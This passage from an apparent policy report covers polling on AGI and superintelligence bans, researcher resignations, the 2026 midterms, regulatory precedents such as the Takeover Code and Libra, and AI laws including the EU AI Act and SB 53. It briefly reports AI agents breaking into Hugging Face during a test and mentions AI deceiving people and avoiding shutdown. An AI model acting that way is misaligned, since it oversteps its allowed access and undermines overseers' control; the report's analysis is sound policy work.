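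Politico also polled people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, support for a pause ranged only from 45 to 51 per cent across the six countries. Respondents chose between an answer that described AI as already advanced enough and one that cited the large benefits more powerful models could bring.

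### How the wording moves the answer

The two results from the AI Policy Institute show that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. Only 21 per cent chose a ban over safety standards, but 63 per cent chose a temporary ban over no regulation. Making the ban temporary presumably increased its appeal, but that can hardly explain a gap of 42 points.

The 68 per cent support for the Sanders and Casar bill is hard to interpret. The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so someone who wanted only the pause may well have said yes. The question also did not offer the alternative of safety standards, which beat a ban by three to one in June.

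The Future of Life Institute's headline figure, 64 per cent against building superhuman AI under current conditions, combines people who would never allow the technology with people who would allow it once it was proven safe. The second group's position is closer to support for licensing than for a ban.

Future of Life Institute publicity quotes its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted companies to develop superintelligence as quickly as possible. His figure would therefore include the roughly 11 per cent who would let companies proceed through normal business decisions, as well as people with no clear view.

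People also tend to agree with several policies if a pollster asks about each one separately. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and about as many wanted regulation like that for medicines. Regulation like that for software was also among the three most popular approaches, although American regulators check software much less closely than medicines before it goes on sale. On these figures, at least a third of respondents must have supported both kinds of regulation.

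Bryson Gillette found that 72 per cent of people who scored high on its test of knowledge about current AI opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored low. But respondents earned points for believing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid shutdown, so the test partly measured how dangerous they thought AI was. Support for unrestricted development was unusually high, at 46 per cent, among people who described themselves as advanced or expert.

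Polls about AI in general are a poor substitute for questions about superhuman AI. In the 2025 survey, supporters of superhuman AI tended to be younger and male, while opponents tended to be older. A year later, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll found that Americans under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A young person may dislike AI's effect on the job market and still want someone to build a system that cures diseases.

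### Opinion after the summer's incidents

The share of adults who said AI was advancing too quickly was almost the same before and after the July attack on Hugging Face and the warnings that followed. It was 63 per cent in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 64 per cent in an October Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

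This doesn't prove that the incidents had no effect, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's figures include almost no one who was unsure. If AP-NORC didn't offer that answer, some unsure respondents presumably chose "about right", which 27 per cent picked, compared with 19 per cent in Pew's survey. Unease about AI had also been growing for years before the attack. By late June, 52 per cent of the 3,488 adults whom Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021.

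In polls taken after the incidents, Politico found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, while ABC found that 33 per cent of respondents saw a "high risk" of extinction. Much of the difference comes from the people who chose "moderate" in Politico's poll. Without them, its figure falls to 37 per cent.

Polls also differ on China. About 8 in 10 people told AP-NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Yet most people in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, taken from 16 to 18 September, said the United States must develop AI faster than China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of them wanted to stop AI completely and that more wanted to slow it down. People who want to slow AI down and stay ahead of China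 need China to slow down too, which neither question covered.

Polls find little public support for building superintelligence quickly and without rules, regardless of who conducts them. Support for a permanent ban is much less certain, and it is lowest when people can choose required safeguards instead.

### What risk messages do to people

In criticising AGI, AI Now argued that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a version of this claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns.

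In experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which worried them more throughout. In a University of Zurich release (2025), Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones. That caution is right because the experiments measured what people worry about, not what institutions do. A small agency would find it harder to investigate both kinds of risk than a reader would to worry about both.

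Worry may not lead to action, either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the risk involves them. They report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more effectively. This fits with Hoes and Gilardi's result, because a frightening headline can change how someone answers a survey without making them write to a legislator.

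None of this research isolates the effect of a company announcing an AGI plan. Bryson Gillette told every respondent that companies including Meta and OpenAI "have stated that they intend to build Superhuman AI", so the poll had no comparison group. Respondents also read that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, a disputed forecast. A pollster could measure the effect by showing the sentence about companies' intentions to only a random half of the sample. Another experiment could attribute the same warning to a chief executive, a departing employee or an outside scientist.

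So far, there are only impressions of how the public has responded to AGI plans. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said after the election that AI executives' public warnings had reinforced people's anxieties. He may be right, but people already distrusted technology companies, as he also pointed out, and they were hearing about cyberattacks and job losses at the same time.

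### Letters and resignations

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, objects to the goal itself and calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is a form of the argument from consent. The Statement doesn't specify who would decide whether either condition had been met, or how.

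Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 signatories at the launch, including five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the actor Stephen Fry. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* shows their political range. Transformer discloses that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher. The range suggests that opposition to superintelligence wasn't confined to one party. It is weaker evidence of how many people share the view, because the organisers chose whom to approach.

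In July 2026, AI workers made a more modest request in their letter "Pacing the Frontier", asking only for the US government's help with slowing down. The signatories know far more than Fry about how the work is going. Asking for a slower pace is also easier to reconcile with staying in the job than asking one's employer to abandon its goal.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September got more attention. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, said neither company was acting responsibly. Other researchers then publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said the risk from present models was low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

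Politicians used these statements almost at once. Sanders cited them in support of his bill, and William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, repeated Coxon's phrase about companies "gambling with our lives" in a video. The Blaze credits the warnings with prompting Amodei's essay of 12 September on slowing down. The timing fits, but the Hugging Face attack could also explain his concern.

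It is harder to show that the resignations changed public opinion. Common Dreams reported the 68 per cent support for the Sanders and Casar bill alongside Coxon's warning. But Data for Progress published that result the day after he resigned, so it probably did most of the interviews before anyone heard from him.

### The elections of November 2026

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races and that well-funded groups favouring AI struggled to turn their spending into victories. One such network, Leading the Future, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in 2025. Its supporters included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

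Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. These results are somewhat weaker evidence of national opinion than they appear. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that 21 of the restrictive measures were in Ohio, and that some only required approvals or changed zoning rules. Cato calls these measures the closest AI came to being on the ballot.

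Surveys give very different impressions of how much AI and data centres mattered to voters. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 per cent of voters in NBC News's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1 per cent. Both could be right, because a voter can call data centres a major factor and still name the cost of living as the main reason for her choice. Buchanan's respondents also wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies, along with health insurers and drug companies.

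It is unknown how many of these voters had AGI in mind. They complained about electricity bills, water and the environment, and some in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless". But opinions about AI played some part. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while people who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard a more general complaint that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of people's control.

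A local vote can still obstruct an AGI plan, whatever the voters' reasons, because companies need data centres to train their models. But it can also just move construction elsewhere. Around the time of the vote, Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

### What to ask about an AGI plan

A person who reads an AGI plan can learn a good deal from whether it answers five questions.

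- Which definition is the company using? A useful answer describes something the system would do, so that people can tell if it doesn't. Jeremy Daly found no definition of superintelligence in the manifesto that Meta published in August 2026.
- What is the date, and is it a goal or a forecast? OpenAI's March 2028 has been both.
- What resources has the company committed? Zuckerberg gave a number of chips in 2024, which is a better answer than most, though a reader should also ask how many were for ordinary products.
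- What would make the company stop? The answer should name an event or a test result, and what the company would do next. OpenAI's preference for "never" building superintelligence over losing control of it names neither.
- Who checks, and can they tell the public what they find? Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether its superalignment team was getting the computing power it had been promised.

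A company can ignore these questions when they come from a stranger. It has more reason to answer a legislator, an attorney general who supervises its nonprofit, or a council deciding whether to approve its data centre. But a council usually has authority over land, water and noise, not over what a company trains, so it might get an answer about AGI and have no legal power to refuse permission because of that answer.

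## How have regulators treated stated plans in other industries?

Regulators in some other industries can act on what a company says it intends. British takeover rules require a bidder to state its plans for the company it wants to buy and to explain any later change to those plans. In the United States, a large shareholder's purpose determines how much it must disclose, and a manufacturer's advertising can lead regulators to treat a food as a drug. Officials have also responded to plans for things that did not yet exist, including a cloned baby and a global currency run by Facebook.

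### Kraft, Cadbury and the Takeover Code

In 2007 the British chocolate maker Cadbury announced that it would close its Somerdale factory, near Bristol, and move production to Poland. In September 2009 the American food company Kraft, which wanted to buy Cadbury, said it believed it could keep the factory open. Kraft took control in February 2010 and within days said the closure would go ahead, with the loss of about 400 jobs, as Just Food reported.

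The Takeover Panel, which supervises takeovers in Britain, publicly criticised Kraft on 26 May 2010. It accepted that Kraft had held "an honest and genuine belief", according to TheBusinessDesk's *Kraft rapped for Cadbury takeover*, but ruled that Kraft should not have made its statement without knowing how far Cadbury had got with the closure. Kraft learned this only at the end of January, when its executives gained access to Cadbury's managers, Baking Business reports.

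Kraft replied that it had "never made a promise or a commitment", only a "statement of belief", according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *U.K. Criticizes Kraft On Cadbury*. BBC's *Kraft criticised over Cadbury factory pledge* nevertheless described a broken promise, and the factory's workers could easily have understood Kraft's statement as one. The Takeover Panel's criticism was its first in almost three years. The Panel could not fine Kraft, as ConfectioneryNews' *Takeover Panel censures Kraft over Cadbury bid* (2010) notes.

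The Panel then changed its rules to make bidders comply with their statements of intention. When the American drug company Pfizer tried to buy its British rival AstraZeneca in 2014, it still made what Fortune (2016) calls a "rather woolly statement" about its long-term commitment to the United Kingdom. Pfizer claimed the statement was legally binding, but its chief executive then admitted to members of parliament that he expected to cut jobs.

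The Takeover Panel's *Post-Offer Undertakings and Intention Statements* (2014) split statements of plans made during takeover bids into two kinds from 12 January 2015. One aim was to let bidders make "informative statements of intention", which suggests that the Panel thought bidders had been discouraged from doing so by having to comply with every statement. The table summarises the two rules as they stood in the Takeover Code (Takeover Panel, 2023).

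| | Post-offer undertaking | Post-offer intention statement |
|---|---|---|
| Test when the bidder makes it | Specific, precise and open to objective assessment; can't depend on the bidder's own judgement | An accurate account of what the bidder intends, made on reasonable grounds |
| If the bidder changes its mind | It must comply anyway, unless a condition it stated in advance applies and the Panel agrees | It may change course, but must consult the Panel and normally announce what it did and why |
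| How long it lasts | The period named in the undertaking | 12 months, unless the statement names another period |
| Follow-up | Written reports at least once a year; the Panel can require an independent supervisor, at the bidder's expense | A published confirmation, at the end of the period, of whether the bidder did what it said |

If a company threatens to break an undertaking, the Panel can ask a court to enforce it. Departing from a stated intention is not in itself a breach, as Conventus Law (2016) explains, but the Panel can punish a bidder whose statement was inaccurate or groundless when it was made. Under these rules, Kraft's belief about Somerdale would be an intention statement that was groundless when it was made.

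Bidders can choose whether to give an undertaking, but they must state their intentions. The offer document must cover the target's future business, research, jobs and headquarters location, and a bidder that plans no changes must say so. In the Takeover Panel's *Offeror Intention Statements* (2024), the Panel's staff reject several excuses for vague statements. A bidder can't say that it has formed no intentions because it is unsure of the savings, or that it will only decide after a strategic review. It also can't defend a statement by showing that other bidders used similar wording. The staff think that a company will almost always have specific intentions by the time it bids.

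The same rules restrict vague hints about the bid. A bidder can't say it "may" improve its offer unless it commits to a particular improvement. According to JD Supra, a company that announces it doesn't intend to bid faces restrictions for six months, unless one of the exceptions it reserved in its statement occurs. So British law already treats some public statements of intention as binding, even though nobody paid for them.

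OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project could not be an undertaking, because it depends on OpenAI's own view of the rival. Its promise to give 20 per cent of its secured computing power to superalignment research probably could have been one, because it specified a share and a period. OpenAI would then have had to report on it to the Panel at least once a year, and outsiders might have learned of a shortfall from those reports without depending on staff to resign and talk.

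### What SoftBank promised about ARM

The Japanese investor SoftBank gave what seem to have been the first such undertakings when it bought the British chip designer ARM in 2016. It promised to at least double ARM's British staff within five years, employ more people abroad and keep the headquarters in Cambridge, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2016). City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won “national interest” backing from Theresa May* put the target at 3,498 British employees by the autumn of 2021. SoftBank also promised to keep the proportion of technical staff at 76.7 per cent, so it couldn't reach the total by hiring only non-technical staff.

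IT Pro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out* notes that some of the employees SoftBank later counted had transferred from SoftBank itself, which the rules allowed. In March 2022, about six months after the five-year undertaking ended, Arm said it would cut up to 15 per cent of its workforce, mostly in Britain and the United States. An undertaking can hold a company to a number for a set period, but it can't ensure that the company will still want to meet that number afterwards.

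According to The In-House Lawyer's *State your intentions*, bidders had given undertakings, which are voluntary but binding, in only a handful of takeovers. The statements of intention that bidders must make therefore matter more in practice. In December 2017, the Takeover Panel's *Statements of Intention and Related Matters* tightened the rules on these statements by requiring bidders to confirm afterwards whether they had kept to their plans.

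Kraft's bid closely resembles an AGI plan in one respect, which is that people other than the company's investors, in this case workers and a town, arrange their lives around what a powerful company says it will do. But a takeover is much easier to supervise. The target is a named company, the Panel already exists, and the rules apply only to statements that a bidder publishes in relation to its offer. If Kraft had praised British factories in a speech a year before its bid, the rules wouldn't have covered the speech unless Kraft repeated its claims during the bid. Most AGI plans are also announced outside any regulated transaction.

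### Schedule 13D: the same stake, a different purpose

In American securities law, an investor's intentions can also determine how much they must disclose. Under the SEC's *Regulation 13D-G*, an investor who acquires more than 5 per cent of a class of a listed company's voting shares must normally report it on Schedule 13D within five business days. The investor must describe on the form any "plans or proposals", which include buying more shares or arranging a merger, according to the law firm Nishimura & Asahi. An investor can file the much shorter Schedule 13G instead if they didn't buy the shares with the purpose or effect of changing or influencing control of the company and they meet certain other conditions.

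Elon Musk used both forms within two days. On 4 April 2022 he reported a stake of about 9 per cent in Twitter on the short form, as a passive investor. The next day he filed the long form. His holding had barely changed, but he had agreed to join Twitter's board and so no longer reported as a passive investor.

The SEC sued Musk in January 2025, alleging that he had reported the stake 11 days late. The deadline in 2022 was ten days, as in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), and it applied to passive investors like him as well as active ones. The SEC therefore didn't have to prove what he was planning, which is much harder than proving that somebody crossed 5 per cent on a particular date.

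A rule that depends on purpose can also make people say less. In February 2025 the SEC's staff said that a shareholder might lose the right to use the short form if it made its support for a company's directors conditional on a change of policy. Some large index fund managers then reportedly took fewer meetings with companies and became less willing to give their views, according to Debevoise's *SEC Provides Additional Clarification Around Schedule 13G Eligibility for Shareholder Engagements* (2026). On 2 September 2026 the staff issued further guidance to reassure them. For example, a shareholder can now meet a company that asks to discuss the shareholder's votes without losing the short form for that reason alone.

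Investors who file the long form can still disclose very little. In one filing that CapEdge reproduces, the investor says it has no present plans beyond those it describes but may "review, reconsider and change" its position at any time, which almost any investor could say. A filer must amend the form if its plans change materially, but people outside the firm can rarely tell when a vague idea became a plan.

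The two-part test is the most useful idea here for thinking about AGI. An investor's purpose matters under the law only if the investor owns enough shares to matter, which is judged by a number that is easy to check. Someone with three shares has nothing to file, even if they have a detailed plan to take over Twitter. A similar test for AGI would exempt the five-person start-up discussed earlier and cover the large company. The large company could still understate its aim, though, and "influencing control" of a company is a far clearer aim than building AGI. Lawyers have decades of examples of it, such as nominating directors or demanding a sale.

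### Intended use

American drug law goes further, because what a company says about its product can determine whether the law covers it. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug includes anything "intended for use in the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease". The definition of a medical device is similar. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations let the agency judge intended use from labels, advertisements, statements by the company's representatives, the product's design and the way the company sells it.

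In May 2009 the FDA told General Mills that its breakfast cereal Cheerios was a drug because of claims on the box, although the cereal itself had not changed. The boxes said that eating the cereal could lower cholesterol by 4 per cent in six weeks, and the FDA read this as a claim to treat or prevent disease.

The genetic-testing company 23andMe sold saliva collection kits and sent customers reports on their ancestry and their risk of various diseases. In November 2013 the FDA, quoting health claims on the company's website, wrote that the service was an unapproved medical device and ordered the company to stop selling it. Within weeks, 23andMe stopped giving new customers health reports but continued to give them ancestry reports. It was still analysing the same kind of sample in the same laboratory, but different law applied because the company had changed the use it offered customers.

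The FDA has also tried to prove an intention that companies denied. In 1996 it claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine, relying partly on internal documents that suggested tobacco companies designed cigarettes for nicotine's effects on the body. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had not given the agency power over tobacco, without deciding whether a product can have an intended use that its maker never advertises. Congress gave the FDA that power in 2009 through a statute that named tobacco products, so the agency no longer had to prove what their makers intended.

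Companies have learned to word their claims to avoid the legal definition of a drug. A firm selling a food supplement can say that it "supports a healthy heart", with a disclaimer, but not that it prevents heart disease. Meta and Anthropic use terms other than "AGI", which shows how easily developers could do the same. The FDA can look beyond the label to the product and how it is sold. Someone trying to establish a developer's aim could similarly look at its hiring, research and internal targets.

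When the FDA judges intended use, it is looking at a product that people can buy or test, and the uses that count, such as curing a disease, are fairly concrete. Once the FDA establishes the intention, many existing rules on trials, labels and manufacturing apply. Establishing that a company intends to build AGI would trigger no comparable rules unless a legislature had already written them.

### Richard Seed's plan to clone people

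The FDA also had to respond to a plan from someone with little means of carrying it out. In January 1998 Richard Seed, a physicist from the Chicago area, said he would open a clinic to clone babies for infertile couples. He had worked on embryo transfer, but he had no laboratory for the project and hadn't raised the money. Less than a year earlier, scientists in Scotland had announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell and the only success in 277 attempts.

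President Clinton used his radio address on 10 January to ask Congress to ban human cloning. Later that month, the FDA's acting head, Michael Friedman, said the agency already had authority over it. In an October letter to research review boards, the FDA said that anyone who wanted to try cloning a human would need its permission to run a clinical trial, which it wouldn't give while serious safety questions remained. Some lawyers doubted that the FDA had this authority, because it meant treating a cloned embryo much like a drug or a biological product. No court has tested the FDA's authority against Seed, who never cloned anyone.

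Congress was less successful in its attempts to ban human cloning. Senate Republicans brought a bill to the floor within five weeks of Seed's announcement. Scientists, patients' groups and biotechnology companies objected that it would also stop researchers from making cloned embryos to study disease. On 11 February, the bill's supporters got only 42 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate. The House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither.

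The FDA's response to Seed was appropriate for someone who probably couldn't carry out his plan. It took little effort, didn't depend on whether he was serious, and applied equally to people who had announced nothing. It was also already in place when a somewhat more capable group appeared. In 2001 FDA investigators visited a West Virginia laboratory connected with Clonaid, a company founded by members of a religious sect, and the laboratory's researchers agreed not to try to clone a person in the United States. The senators, by contrast, hurriedly wrote a permanent ban so broad that they lost support from people who also opposed cloning babies.

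The cloning of Dolly the sheep was the main cause of these measures, though Seed gave politicians a specific person to respond to and a deadline for acting. California had banned human cloning before he spoke, and Clinton had already asked for a federal law in 1997. Nineteen European countries signed a treaty protocol against cloning on 12 January 1998, days after his announcement, but they had finished drafting it the year before.

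Like the AGI described in the most optimistic plans, a cloned baby was something many people feared and nobody knew how to make safely. Unlike AGI, a cloned baby would have been recognisable to everyone. Somebody could also refuse permission before the last step, which was placing an embryo in a woman.

### Facebook's Libra

Facebook's plan for Libra, a digital currency, is the closest match to an AGI plan because a very rich company announced something that didn't exist and many governments believed it might succeed. On 18 June 2019 Facebook and 27 partners, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, published a white paper for the currency, which would be backed by a reserve of bank deposits and government debt. They hoped to launch it in the first half of 2020. Facebook had more than two billion users, so Libra would have become one of the world's most widely used currencies if even a modest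 share of them had adopted it.

Officials responded very quickly:

- On the day of the announcement, Maxine Waters, who chaired the financial services committee of the House of Representatives, asked Facebook to stop work until Congress and regulators had examined the plan. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that Libra must not become a sovereign currency.
- On 2 July Waters and other Democrats repeated the request in a letter to Facebook's executives.
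- On 16 and 17 July David Marcus, who led the project, testified to committees of the Senate and the House. He promised that Facebook wouldn't offer Libra until it had dealt with regulators' concerns and received the appropriate approvals.
- In October a working group of the G7 countries said that no global currency of this kind should start operating until its sponsors had addressed the risks. Mark Zuckerberg testified to the House on 23 October.

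None of the requests to stop was legally binding, but Libra's backers retreated over the following two and a half years. PayPal left on 4 October 2019. Four days later two senators wrote to the heads of Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that regulators would look closely at all their payment business if they stayed, and all three left on 11 October. In April 2020 the remaining members proposed a simpler design, with separate coins each tied to one national currency. They renamed the project Diem that December, withdrew their application for a Swiss licence in May 2021 and tried to launch in the United States through Silvergate, a California bank. On 31 January 2022 they announced that they were selling the project's assets to Silvergate.

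People inside the project blame the authorities for its failure. Diem's chief executive, Stuart Levey, said at the time of the sale that talks with federal regulators had made it clear that the project couldn't go ahead. In 2024 Marcus called the project's end a political killing, saying that officials had privately discouraged banks from taking part after the project had answered every legal objection. Both men had reasons to blame somebody else, and officials' private conversations are hard to check. But their account fits the record reasonably well, particularly since three payment companies left within days of the senators' letter.

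Distrust of Facebook probably mattered as much as the currency did. In July 2019 the FTC fined the company $5 billion over its handling of users' data. Other firms' dollar-linked digital coins grew enormously while regulators were delaying Diem, so officials can't have considered the technology itself unacceptable. They objected to Facebook in particular launching it to so many people, and were therefore judging the company's means and conduct as well as its plan.

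In September 2020 the European Commission proposed a regulation on crypto-assets, which became law in 2023. Libra clearly influenced its strict rules for coins that aim to hold a stable value, but it wasn't the only cause. European financial regulators had advised the Commission to consider new rules in January 2019, five months before Libra's white paper. The regulation imposes extra duties on "significant" coins, judged by criteria such as having more than 10 million holders. It also specifies what a coin's white paper must contain and creates liability for misleading ones. So officials first reacted to an announcement, but legislators based the lasting duties on whether a company offers a coin and how large the coin is.

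Facebook's white paper on Libra gave regulators much more detail than any AGI plan has. It described the reserve, the governing body and the technical design, so central bankers could say exactly what was wrong with it. Libra also needed licences, banks and payment companies, and each requirement gave officials a chance to refuse. A developer training a model needs chips and electricity, but generally doesn't need a financial regulator's approval or partners who fear losing their own approval.

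### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the plan was about | Who could act | The step that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover bid | A named company | Takeover Panel | Making an offer |
| Schedule 13D | Control of a listed company | SEC | Passing 5 per cent |
| Intended use | A product and what it is for | FDA | Testing it on people or selling it |
| Human cloning | A cloned baby | FDA, on its own reading of the law | Trying it in a patient |
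| Libra | A currency with a published design | Central banks and licensing authorities | Launching it |
| AGI plan | Disputed | Depends on the country | None that everyone accepts |

In these cases, an announcement alone rarely created a heavy legal duty. It mattered when the speaker also had the means to act or was about to do something specific, such as make a bid, buy a large stake or put a product on sale. The statement then helped determine which rules applied, served as evidence, or helped officials identify whom to question. Seed and Facebook drew a political reaction without taking any such step, but the FDA had power over Seed, and regulators over Libra, because both projects would have needed permission even if they had not been announced.

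People also tend to state their purpose more vaguely when rules penalise them for stating it, as the index funds and the supplement makers did. The Takeover Code largely avoids this problem because every bidder has to state its intentions specifically, so a company gains nothing by keeping quiet. The Code also lets a company change its plans if it explains why.

Somebody reacted in all of these cases, so they can't show how often officials ignore a plan and turn out to be right. They are also least useful for judging the most worrying risk from AGI, that a system could do harm before its release. Regulators could wait for Kraft's offer or Libra's launch because little could go wrong before then, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the company had offered them to anyone.

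## What do AI laws already require of a company that plans to build AGI?

Announcing a plan to build AGI does not bring a company under any of the main AI laws in the United States, the European Union or China. The American and European laws mostly apply to a developer that trains, or begins to train, a model with more than a set amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). Some of them refer to what a company intends or expects, but only about a particular model or training run.

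### The American order that covered intent

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, came closest to regulating a company's plans. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These were large general-purpose models that could do, or could easily be modified to do, seriously dangerous things, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons or evading human control through deception. A system that met OpenAI's definition of AGI would almost certainly have qualified.

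A company had to tell the government about "any ongoing or planned activities" to train such models and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights, how it guarded them, and the results of its red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

An AGI plan could plausibly have counted as "demonstrating an intent". But the order required reports only for models above a technical threshold, set at 10^26 computing operations unless the Commerce Department chose another. A start-up with an AGI plan but no large training run planned would probably have had nothing to report.

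The order also covered anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though real training is slower. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips, about as many as xAI installed in Memphis in 2024. The government would therefore often have heard about the hardware before the training run.

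The Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. In January 2024 it sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have had to notify the department every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The department would then have sent questions for the company to answer within 30 days.

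The proposal relied on plans that would appear in a company's budget and schedule rather than on a vague intention, and nobody would have had to define AGI. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were then above the thresholds, and that complying would take all of them together 5,000 hours a year, which is very little for companies of that size. However, six months is short compared with most AGI plans, and the answers would have been confidential, so the public would not have seen them.

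President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), before the department had finalized the rule. Three days later, he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025).

### The European Union's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, doesn't use the term AGI. It regulates "general-purpose AI models" and puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so the European Commission doesn't have to test the model before the duties apply.

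Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". According to the Act's preamble, developers set aside computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines told them to estimate the total computing power before starting a large pretraining run.

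The European duty therefore depends on what a company knows about a particular model, not on its intention to build AGI. A developer that hopes to have AGI by 2028 doesn't yet know that any particular model will pass 10^25 operations, but one that has booked the chips and scheduled the training run does. The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

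Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires providers to test and secure the models, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce the risks, including those from development as well as from sale or use.

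Companies can sign a code of practice to show compliance. A signatory divides each risk into tiers and must estimate, with reasons, when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this requirement, and Meta refused to sign. The estimates go to the AI Office, and the public may never see them. But if a chief executive predicted AGI within two years while the company estimated that it would not reach a dangerous new capability for five, officials would have good reason to ask about the difference.

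These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act is weakest on models that a company keeps to itself. It exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, if they aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. OpenAI plans to automate much of its own research by March 2028. It could argue that a model used only for that research was internal, and the Commission could reply that the research was essential to ChatGPT. Whether the Act covers such a model matters because a company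 that automates AI research may have its most capable system well before selling it.

### California: intention after training begins

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also refers to intention. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations to train it, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). So a company's intention counts only once it has begun training. Without the words "or intends to use", a developer halfway through a run could say it hadn't yet used enough computing power to be covered.

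California could move this point earlier. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, "with an aim toward allowing earlier determinations if possible".

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage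 the risk.

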